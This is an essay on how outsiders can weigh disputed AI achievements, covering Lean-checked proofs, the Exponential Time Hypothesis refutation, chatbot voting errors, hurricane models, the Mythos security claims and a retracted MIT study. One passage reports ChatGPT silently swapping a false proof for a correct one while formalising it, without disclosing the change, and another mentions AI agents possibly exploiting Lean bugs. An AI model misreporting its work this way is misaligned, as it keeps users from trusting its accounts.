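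Tao's slides also contain a capability claim, that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing. Unlike the declaration's central point, this claim could become false as AI improves, so it needs a date.

### When the definition keeps moving

Accepting that a score has a limited meaning can lead to a different error, changing the definition of an ability every time a system meets it. Suppose somebody says AI can't do real mathematics because it has never solved an important open problem. When it solves one, they say real mathematics means inventing theories. If it invents a theory, they say it didn't care about the answer. No result could count against this view, so it is no longer a claim about what AI can do.

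Some changes of definition are justified. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) notes that people were comparing the Navier–Stokes result with AI's earlier victories in fields such as chess and Go, which were once thought to exemplify human intellect. Chess programs showed that a machine can beat the world champion and be unable to do almost anything else. It was reasonable to conclude from this that chess is a poorer test of general intelligence than people had supposed, but not to deny that the machine could play chess.

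A reader can check whether the critic admits that the system met the old standard, and whether anyone held the new standard before the result came out. The medallists do well on both. They say plainly that AI solves major problems, and Gowers described the view that understanding comes first in an essay about 25 years ago, long before these systems existed.

The researcher M. Levent Doğan makes a fair objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that understanding matters most, but observes that universities have long hired and promoted mathematicians for the papers they produce. He writes that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it.

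Defenders of AI can change definitions too. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has always evolved and that AI will change it again. The history supports him. But if "understanding" can be redefined to include whatever AI systems produce, the claim that they increase it can't be proved wrong either. Companies do something similar when they present a score on bug fixes as a measure of software engineering.

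A critic may reasonably move from asking whether AI code passes tests to asking whether maintainers would accept it, and then whether anyone uses the product. But a critic who said in 2023 that AI couldn't fix real bugs, and now says that fixing bugs was never the point, should first acknowledge that the original claim is no longer true.

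## Look for a test that would settle the dispute

A useful critique implies that a particular new test will come out differently from what the claim's defenders expect. Critics can therefore say in advance which result would prove them wrong, and once they have, they can't change the standard later.

A written prediction should include the test, the result to expect if the critique is right, and the result to expect if it is wrong. Recording it before the test helps prevent arguments afterwards about what counts as a large effect. In July 2025, for example, someone could have turned Ng's objection to Microsoft's medical study into this prediction: "If the doctors scored badly mainly because they had no books, doctors with books will close more than half of the gap with the AI system. If not, they will close less than half." When Microsoft ran the test, references closed 14 points of the 61-point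 gap, which is less than half.

A test can't settle a dispute if both sides expect the same result. Marcus and Chan would probably both expect a reasoning model from early 2025 to fail at a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle but write a correct program for solving it, so running Apple's puzzles again wouldn't show which is right about reasoning.

### What Lean checks

When a company announces that its AI system has proved a theorem, the obvious objection is that the proof may contain a mistake. If it does, a complete check will find a step that doesn't follow. Human referees can spend months on a long proof and still miss that step, so AI companies often translate their proofs into Lean, the program that verified the solution to Erdős problem 728. The process works like this:

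1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, with a definition of every term that Lean's library lacks.
2. They write the proof in the same language, as a chain of very small steps.
3. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If one doesn't, the kernel rejects the proof.
4. The user asks Lean which axioms the proof relies on. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and carry on, but the gap then shows up in this list. For *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formal proof of an older theorem about fluids, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms.
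5. A person compares the formal theorem with the problem that mathematicians wanted to solve.

Lean can't do the last step, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes as the crucial part left to people. Fortunately, the theorem is short even when the proof is enormous. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) puts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof at about 230,000 lines of Lean, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with Claude in November at about 17 million. People can trust the result without reading all those lines, as long as someone reads the theorem very closely. For instance, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative, so a theorem written without accounting for this may be true in Lean but false in ordinary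 mathematics.

A bug in Lean itself could also let a bad proof through. In the comments on the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader said they had heard from better-informed people that such bugs almost never matter except in examples built to exploit them. Another replied that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might build such examples. The best protection is a separate program that compares a proof with a reference version of the theorem and a list of permitted axioms. Rute (2025) argued in a forum for Lean users that any error in such a program should shock people as much as a bug in Lean's kernel. OpenAI published instructions for checking its Navier–Stokes proof with Comparator, a program of this kind.

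Even a perfect check leaves several questions open:

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | Lean's kernel |
| Does the proof rely on an unproved assumption? | Lean's list of axioms |
| Is the formal theorem the famous problem? | People who read both |
| Is the written paper correct too? | Referees |
| Whose ideas did the AI system use? | Dated drafts and training records |
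| How much did people help? | The logs and prompts |

### Objections to the Navier–Stokes proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which requires a proof of any one of four statements about how fluids move, labelled A to D. Under A and B, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, with no outside force, will move smoothly forever. Under C and D, some combination of smooth starting motion and smooth outside force makes the motion break down. The statements within each pair differ only in whether space is infinite or repeats in a regular pattern. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of C and D in which a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

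After OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result on a press call, a journalist pointed out that nobody had seen the proof. Within days, OpenAI published a paper and the Lean files, so that objection no longer applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* then argued that the company's decision not to claim the prize was more revealing than anything else in the documents. But a company with a correct proof might also not claim the prize, especially during a dispute over credit, so the decision was very weak evidence that OpenAI doubted its proof.

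A more serious possibility was that the Lean theorem might not match the Clay problem, since even a small omission could change what was proved. By 2023, the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown that a version of the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, breaks down under a rough force. The hard part was making the force smooth, so a formal theorem without that condition would have been much less impressive. Anyone can check for such omissions without relying on OpenAI's wording, because Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* contains a separate Lean version of the four Clay statements that predates OpenAI's proof. Even that version required choices, such as how to define a rate of change at time zero, when there is no earlier moment to compare with.

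Many mathematicians objected to the force itself. Liu writes that the version with a force "is not the unforced Millennium Problem", is probably much easier and is less interesting. Scientific American, which covered the announcement in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, explained that opinions differ because the Clay Institute included the force in its equations, but most experts leave it out because they assumed it made no difference. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". So the objection is valid against the claim that OpenAI showed a fluid can break down without a force, but not against the claim that it solved the Clay problem.

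Critics who thought the force was essential should have predicted that the unforced problem would stay unsolved, at least for a while. But on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a proof that a fluid can break down without any outside force. They used AI heavily and published a Lean version. Their proof doesn't show that OpenAI's method would have worked without the force. Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the November proof starts from an approximate solution found numerically and then proves that an exact one lies nearby. OpenAI's September proof was analytical. When Liu wrote in November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released the numerical part of their proof, so outsiders could not check all of it.

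### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

The most technical objection came in October from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean files and found that their arguments differ. For example, to bound one quantity, the paper uses four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the Lean proof uses five. The Lean files also prove a different bound on the pressure by a different method.

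For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When x is 0, the expression equals 1, but that product equals −1. They asked for a Lean version of this proof, and ChatGPT returned one that Lean accepted because it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. An AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result can repair or replace the argument it started from.

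The objection is right about the paper, which needs refereeing like any other, but it doesn't undermine the claim that OpenAI's system proved the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, but that result covers all possible texts, and people can still check one short theorem.

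The mismatches they found are in the intermediate steps, but Liu cites their work for a dispute over whether OpenAI's formal statement captures the informal one. A reader who knew only Liu's summary might think the theorem itself was in doubt.

### Credit and human help

Lean accepts a correct proof regardless of who had the idea. According to Quanta Magazine, both Buckmaster's team and OpenAI relied on a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed, and Fefferman called those two the heroes of the story. OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected to Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had been using OpenAI's tools, among others, for their own work. It denies that its staff or agents saw that work before its release, but says it can't rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

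A critic who thinks the model learned the approach from Buckmaster's drafts should expect those drafts, or text derived from them, to be in the training data. Only OpenAI can search that data, so the allegation will remain unresolved until it lets an independent party check. A correct proof is not evidence either way of whether the model learned from the drafts.

OpenAI's own account gives more detail about human help. Staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, as well as easier problems. After about 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. They later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and had received this kind of guidance. The proof arrived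 88 hours after the first agents started, and translating it into Lean took another 17 hours.

This supports the claim that AI agents wrote the proof, but not the stronger claim that they needed only the problem statement. To test that, OpenAI could give the same model only the statement, let it work without intervening, and report how often it succeeds. This would be expensive, since Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing bill for the original run at several million dollars. The result also shows little about what one person with a subscription could get from the same model, because the run would have used about a century of agent time if all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours.

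### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that computer scientists had relied on since 1999. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

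Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis was that none could avoid exponential growth: for some fixed number c above zero, every method would need at least about 2^(cn) steps. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's method is

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

where the O allows for a constant multiplier. What matters is that the fraction log log n / √log n keeps shrinking as n grows. With logarithms to base 2 and no multiplier, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, 0.13 when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000. Whatever value of c somebody proposes, the fraction eventually falls below it, so the hypothesis is false.

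Those sizes of n also explain the best-known objection, that the method is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the method's two versions simply tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least around 2^131,071 switches and rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The objection is therefore correct, and it rules out claims that the method will speed up chip design or scheduling. It doesn't undermine the refutation, because the hypothesis was about how running time grows as n increases without limit. The refutation leaves open whether P equals NP, a more famous question about whether problems like 3-SAT have truly fast solutions.

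Szeider also checked the Lean theorem against the intended result, which Lean can't do, and found that the theorem states it correctly, though with a weaker running-time bound than the paper's. So Lean verified that the hypothesis is false, but the exact formula above depends on the written proof.

许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside review of the written proof. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo described the first version of the proof as completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer one before publication.

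It was fair to call the draft unreadable, but if the argument itself had been too tangled for people to understand, simpler versions should have been slow to appear. The researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simplified proofs within days, and Anthropic published a proof of its own. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a still simpler one.

Results that nobody has checked in Lean don't have this certainty. In October OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu reports that about half were unverified at the time, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, which is probably an undercount, since few people could have read many of the papers by then. Liu also lists 11 OpenAI preprints in which OSVerify, an AI checker he helped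 develop, found mistakes. That list comes from a table of selected successes, so it doesn't show how common mistakes are in the rest.

### Rerunning a test of chatbots' voting answers

When proof is impossible, the most direct test is often to repeat the experiment without the alleged flaw. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

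Anthropic objected that part of the test was run through the interface programmers use to build Claude into their own products, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. This is a good objection because it is easy to turn into a prediction. If it is right, Claude should make far fewer mistakes on the website that ordinary voters use. The nonprofit says it got comparable results there. If so, the interface doesn't explain Claude's poor score.

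The reply deserves more weight the more questions the nonprofit repeated. Suppose the website version really got only 14% wrong, like the average chatbot. With about 75 questions on each interface, a test would clearly detect the difference between 14% and one in three about four times out of five. With 15 questions on each, it would usually miss the difference, so a "comparable" result would be very weak evidence that the interfaces perform alike.

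We can also calculate how a good rerun should change someone's mind. Say a reader thinks Anthropic's explanation has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, a rerun has an 80% chance of showing a clear improvement, and if it is wrong, a 5% chance. A rerun that shows no clear improvement then lowers the reader's estimate to about 17%. The explanation could still be right, and the nonprofit is defending its own work, so a second rerun by somebody else would be worth having.

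The other chatbots' results are evidence against a different objection, that the questions were unreasonably hard or the marking too strict. If all seven were asked the same number of questions, the four not named above got only about 7% wrong on average, so a system could evidently do well on this test.

Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Here too, a rerun can show whether it has, though the questions will need updating for the next election. The October figures remain a fair record of what voters might have been told that month.

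### Scoring hurricane forecasts

Forecasts avoid contamination because nobody can train a model on the path of a storm that hasn't formed. Sceptics could reasonably worry that an AI weather model trained on past weather would do well on old storms and badly on new ones. If they're right, the model's accuracy should drop during a live season.

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In August 2026 Google DeepMind published one in *Nature* whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The 2026 season then provided new storms on which to test DeepMind's model. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026), compares its forecasts up to 6 September with the center's official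 ones. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as well.

The scoring leaves little to argue about, because the error is the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions at a given time. If the official five-day forecast missed by 200 miles, a forecast that was 30% better missed by 140. The official forecasters are also a strong human baseline because they are professionals doing their normal job with all their usual tools, unlike the doctors in Microsoft's first study.

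A critic would do better to question the number of storms. Forecasters issue many forecasts for each storm, and their errors tend to be similar, so 100 forecasts of five storms are much less informative than 100 forecasts of 100 storms. If the AI model and the official forecasts were equally good, the model would still do better on all five storms in a sample of five about 3% of the time. "Up to 30%" is also the model's best result across several forecast lengths, and five-day forecasts can be scored only for storms that last long enough.

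If the lead was luck, it should shrink in the second half of the season, which runs to the end of November, and vanish over several seasons. A critic who thinks the model will fail on a rare kind of storm should name the kind before one forms. AFP reported in November that the center ranks the model among its best tools. That is encouraging, but the scored forecasts for the whole season are better evidence.

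### What happened after the Mythos announcement

Sometimes nobody runs the right test, and people have to rely on later events to settle the dispute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, and kept it from general release. According to one widely repeated figure, Mythos could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for its predecessor.

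Critics pointed out that Anthropic had tested Mythos on a version of the browser that lacked some important defences, and that nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which had since been fixed. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. These facts came from Anthropic's own report. They refute the claim that Mythos could break into a browser 72% of the time, because hundreds of attempts on the same two flaws are closer to two tests than to hundreds. They don't show that Mythos was poor at finding flaws in other software.

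Other critics cited an outside analysis in which much smaller, freely available models found many of the same flaws. How much this shows depends on the task those models were given. Spotting a mistake in a passage of code that somebody has picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program, and a model that flags everything will also "find" every flaw. A decisive test would give the larger model and the smaller ones the same complete programs and the same budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms each one reported.

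The two objections also imply different levels of risk. If Mythos was weaker than Anthropic suggested, there was less to worry about. If cheap models could do the same work, Mythos was less special, but far more people could already use AI to find flaws.

The number of recorded security flaws doubled in 2026, whereas anyone who thought that AI's ability to find flaws was mostly hype should have predicted an ordinary year. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that the security firm VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the number.

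The totals are strong evidence that AI systems find many real flaws, but weaker evidence about Mythos, because they combine the work of many models and people. More people were probably looking for flaws, too. The totals fit the objection about smaller models at least as well as they fit Anthropic's account.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. If the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws will grow with the total, from fewer than 700 at the 2025 total to 1,400 at 100,000.

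VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's own record was more critical. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had been fixed. That is a sound objection to any claim that the project had already made software much safer.

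The low number of fixes is a poor objection to the claim that the flaws exist, since a maintainer may take months to fix a real one. Of the 5,083 flaws on the list, 217 have been fixed, so if every fix was for a real flaw, between 217 and 5,083 of them are real. A critic who suspects most of the reports are false alarms should predict that maintainers will reject most of the remaining 4,866, and a defender should predict that they will confirm most of them.

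## Judge the sources when you cannot judge the argument

The right test may be months away, and an outsider may not be able to understand it when it comes. Few people could understand either side of the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example. An outsider can still learn something by checking what the people arguing have seen, what they stand to gain and how often they have been right.

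### A novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave philosophers the standard version of this problem. Two people who both claim expertise contradict each other in front of a novice. The novice has no opinion of their own that they trust, and no time to become an expert. Goldman asked whether such a person can have good reasons for believing one more than the other, and examined five kinds of evidence:

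1. The arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
2. How many other experts agree with each
3. What third parties think of each one's expertise, including degrees and other credentials
4. Each expert's interests and biases
5. Each expert's track record

Most of an expert's argument rests on statements that only other experts can check, but a novice can still watch how each side handles objections. If one side answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs, because a well-coached witness has both. In the argument over Apple's puzzles, someone who knew nothing about language models could have noticed that Marcus's seven replies didn't address the objection about impossible crossings, and that Lawsen kept his conclusion after correcting the calculation behind it. These lapses don't settle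 who was right about reasoning, but they are good places to look more closely.

Counting experts is riskier than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be the events that two experts endorse it. The value of their endorsements depends on how much likelier they are if H is true than if it is false:

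P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The first fraction on the right is the value of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is equally likely to follow X whether the claim is true or false, the second fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing.

Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Someone who starts out 50% confident in a claim should move to 80% after one expert endorses it, and to 94% after a second does, if the two worked independently. If the second expert only repeats the first, confidence should stay at 80%. Repeated errors can expose copying. Tom's Hardware gave the same inflated sample size for the 95% study as Fortune had, so its article was probably not based on a separate reading of the study. But an expert who checks a colleague's reasoning and finds no holes adds some support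 for the claim, even without new data.

Credentials go out of date quickly in AI. A researcher with a celebrated paper from 2015 may never have used a current agent, and Bowman found that even newly published analyses tended to study models nearly three years old. The relevant credential may also be outside AI. Ng's objection to Microsoft's study was about how doctors work, which a doctor is well placed to know.

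### Interests on both sides

Goldman cites a 1999 review of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That looks like bias, although companies may also prefer to sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a favourable report from an interested party is unsurprising and therefore weak evidence. An unfavourable one deserves extra weight, as with Anthropic's report that Mythos rarely succeeded without the two Firefox flaws.

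In AI, many of the people who know the newest systems best work for the companies that sell them. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator. This suspicion is reasonable for forecasts and other claims that outsiders can't check. Applied to every claim, it would discard much of the available knowledge, and it is irrelevant to a proof that anyone can check with Lean.

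Critics have incentives too. UpToDate had a commercial interest in the medical comparison it criticised, and several of the researchers who accused Chatbot Arena of unfairness worked for a company with its own models on the leaderboard. An academic who has predicted failure for ten years has a reputation to protect. Since nearly everyone in these disputes has some interest, it often helps to ask whether a particular statement depends on trusting the person who made it.

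### Track records

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can check some of an expert's past answers, even though this seems to require expertise, because some statements become easy to check with time. Only an astronomer can say today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens.

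The same applies to predictions about AI. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Williams adds that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

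Somebody who gave the Olympiad result a 30% chance would have given it 13 times the probability that the tournament group did. That counts considerably in their favour, but it is one question, and people tend to remember spectacular misses. Ball's article includes the claim that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Each side can keep supplying examples indefinitely. A fair comparison would need a list of dated predictions, including the dull ones, that somebody compiled before knowing how they turned out.

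### Anderson's criteria

Goldman ended his article with "neither elation nor gloom". Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She offered criteria that she thought anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily apply, and demonstrated them on climate change.

| Criterion | What to look for | Difficulty in AI disputes |
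|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A ladder from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field | Some of the best-informed people publish little |
| Honesty | Funding from someone with a stake, past fabrication, misrepresenting opponents | Most parties have a stake |
| Responsibility | Submitting to peer review, sharing data, answering objections, telling colleagues before the press | Companies routinely announce results first |
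| Consensus | Surveys of experts, reviews of research, reports from scientific academies | A consensus may form only after the system is obsolete |

Some of these transfer well. Anderson describes an evolution denier who says there are no fossils linking one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the original statement. A listener can see that this is no answer without knowing any palaeontology. In the same way, a reader without any computer science can notice when somebody is told that AI agents now complete 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and replies that they complete 2.5%.

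The rule about going to the press first is less reliable. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was correct even though journalists heard about it first, while Google's claim about its agents' operating system is still unresolved. An early announcement shows how much readers have to take on trust for now, but it is weak evidence that the claim is false.

Consensus is the hardest criterion to use. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts agree, which suits climate science because its experts have had decades to reach agreement. Experts haven't settled a dispute about a model that came out last month, and a clinic choosing software can't always wait until they do. Philosophers have also questioned how easy the criteria are to use, since many schools don't teach students how to find and read reviews of research. Even knowing which field's experts to consult can take some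 expertise.

### How much the existence of a critique should matter

"Experts have criticised this study" is true of nearly every prominent AI result, so it is very weak evidence against any one of them. The following rates are invented to illustrate how weak. Suppose that a reader is 70% confident in a claim, and that critiques greet 95% of false claims and 80% of true ones. When a critique appears, the reader's confidence should become:

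(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.66

The reader's confidence in the claim falls by only four points. Suppose instead the reader learns that a critique has survived both the authors' reply and someone else's reanalysis of the data, which happens to 50% of false claims and 5% of true ones. Confidence should then fall to 19%.

| What the reader learns | If the claim is false | If the claim is true | Confidence, starting from 70% |
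|---|---|---|---|
| A critique appeared | 95% | 80% | 66% |
| A critique survived reply and reanalysis | 50% | 5% | 19% |
| A critique appeared but did not survive | 45% | 75% | 80% |
| No critique appeared | 5% | 20% | 90% |

If every critique gets a reply and a reanalysis, as the third row assumes, a failed critique should leave the reader more confident in the original claim than before anyone objected.

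The ratio between the two middle columns is what matters. The rates are nearly equal in the first row but differ by a factor of ten in the second. A careless reanalysis would shrink that factor. If flawed critiques survived against 20% of true claims instead of 5%, confidence would fall only to 48%.

The last row is the most dangerous to apply. A lack of criticism is reassuring only if competent people have looked for problems and could have found them. A claim can go almost unchallenged because the evidence isn't public, or because the people who would spot the problems work in another field and never read it.

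### The paper that impressed two eminent economists

Both of those things happened to the student paper that MIT disavowed in May 2025. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. It reported that a large American company, which he did not name, had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed recipes for new materials. Teams reportedly received the tool in three waves, in random order, starting in May 2022, so he could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

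He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes. The top researchers nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. In a survey, 82% of the scientists said they were less satisfied with their work.

Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize in economics, called the study "fantastic". His MIT colleague David Autor said he was "floored". The study was cited in testimony to Congress that same month, and *Nature* covered it soon after.

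Kevin Dugan and Justin Lahart of the Wall Street Journal later reconstructed what went wrong in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (2025). They report that a computer scientist named Charles Elkan emailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025. Elkan, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, thought the tool sounded too good for its date. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret.

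The professors investigated and took the matter to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. Meanwhile, Corning had complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com, and the organisation found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it.

In its statement of 16 May, MIT also asked the site hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn. MIT had already told the author to request this, but he had not. Acemoglu and Autor said in a joint statement that nobody should rely on the findings.

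MIT cited student privacy in not publishing the results of its review, and has never said publicly whether the data existed. Corning and 3M told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. He told other students that the data were real and that, after the company tried to pull out, he had faked an agreement to use them.

The correction reached outsiders slowly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report dated 27 March 2025 and a European Central Bank document dated 1 April among those that referred to the paper. Both came out after MIT had begun its confidential review, which their writers could not have known about.

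The collapse of this paper leaves the question of whether AI helps materials scientists where it stood before November 2024.

### What praise is worth without the data

Acemoglu and Autor could judge whether the experiment, as described, would answer an important question, and their praise was good evidence that it would. But they had not watched the experiment take place, and a well-written account of invented data can look just like an account of real data.

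Suppose an eminent reader would praise 90% of such papers whether or not the data were real. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the praise doesn't change the probability that the data are real. Praise from ten more readers of the same document wouldn't change it either, nor would approval from a journal's referees unless they asked for something beyond the text.

Biased assimilation, the preference for agreeable findings described earlier, doesn't easily explain the professors' enthusiasm. Dugan and Lahart point out that the results fit poorly with both men's views. Autor hoped AI would narrow the gap between workers, and Acemoglu doubted it would make them much more productive.

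Anderson's ladder explains the mistake better, provided one picks the right field. Both men stand near the top of it in economics. On how laboratories invent materials, they are scientists from another discipline. The materials scientist Ben Shindel, in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025), listed what a specialist might have noticed:

- Very few companies employ so many researchers spread so evenly across such different materials.
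- The paper measured how new each material's crystal structure was with a technique that specialists find difficult, and gave almost no details.
- It also reduced a material's quality to a single number, although much of what matters, such as durability and ease of manufacture, is hard to measure that way.

Shindel wrote this on the day of MIT's announcement and admits to having the benefit of hindsight. When the paper came out, the chemist Robert Palgrave publicly doubted its measure of novelty, but Shindel suspects that specialists' doubts had no quick way to reach the economists discussing the paper.

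Readers could spot some warning signs without knowing any chemistry. A table in the appendix marked an estimate of 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105, as significant at the 1% level. That level normally requires an estimate about 2.58 times its standard error, and this one was 1.86 times. Honest researchers make this kind of mistake too, so it was only a reason to ask questions. Dugan and Lahart also compared two drafts and found that the number of teams had dropped from 421 in April 2024 to 221 in September.

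The easiest question to ask was who besides the author had seen the data or spoken to the company. The same question applies to outside experts who praise an AI company's demonstration, since they may have seen only what the company chose to show them. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, by contrast, had the whole written proof when they reviewed OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They had also proposed the hypothesis themselves, so they had little reason to be generous.

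### Whether a hunch is worth anything

A reader with no expert to consult may still feel that a result sounds wrong. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) measured how accurate such feelings are. In the study, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged which of 27 prominent findings had held up when other researchers repeated the original studies. The participants were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

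This is only slightly better than chance. The participants were also too trusting. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou said in a Social Science Space interview, *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), that laypeople had expected about 75% of findings to replicate, when the rate in large replication projects was around 50% to 60%.

By the same arithmetic as before, a layperson's "no" should lower confidence from 70% to 62%, or to 53% if the layperson knows the strength of the evidence. This assumes that people are equally accurate about sound and unsound findings. On these numbers, an informed hunch should lower confidence more than the bare news that a critique exists, but far less than a critique that has survived a reanalysis. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou suggest treating common sense as a red flag that calls for more evidence. Researchers have also tried pooling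 predictions in betting markets.

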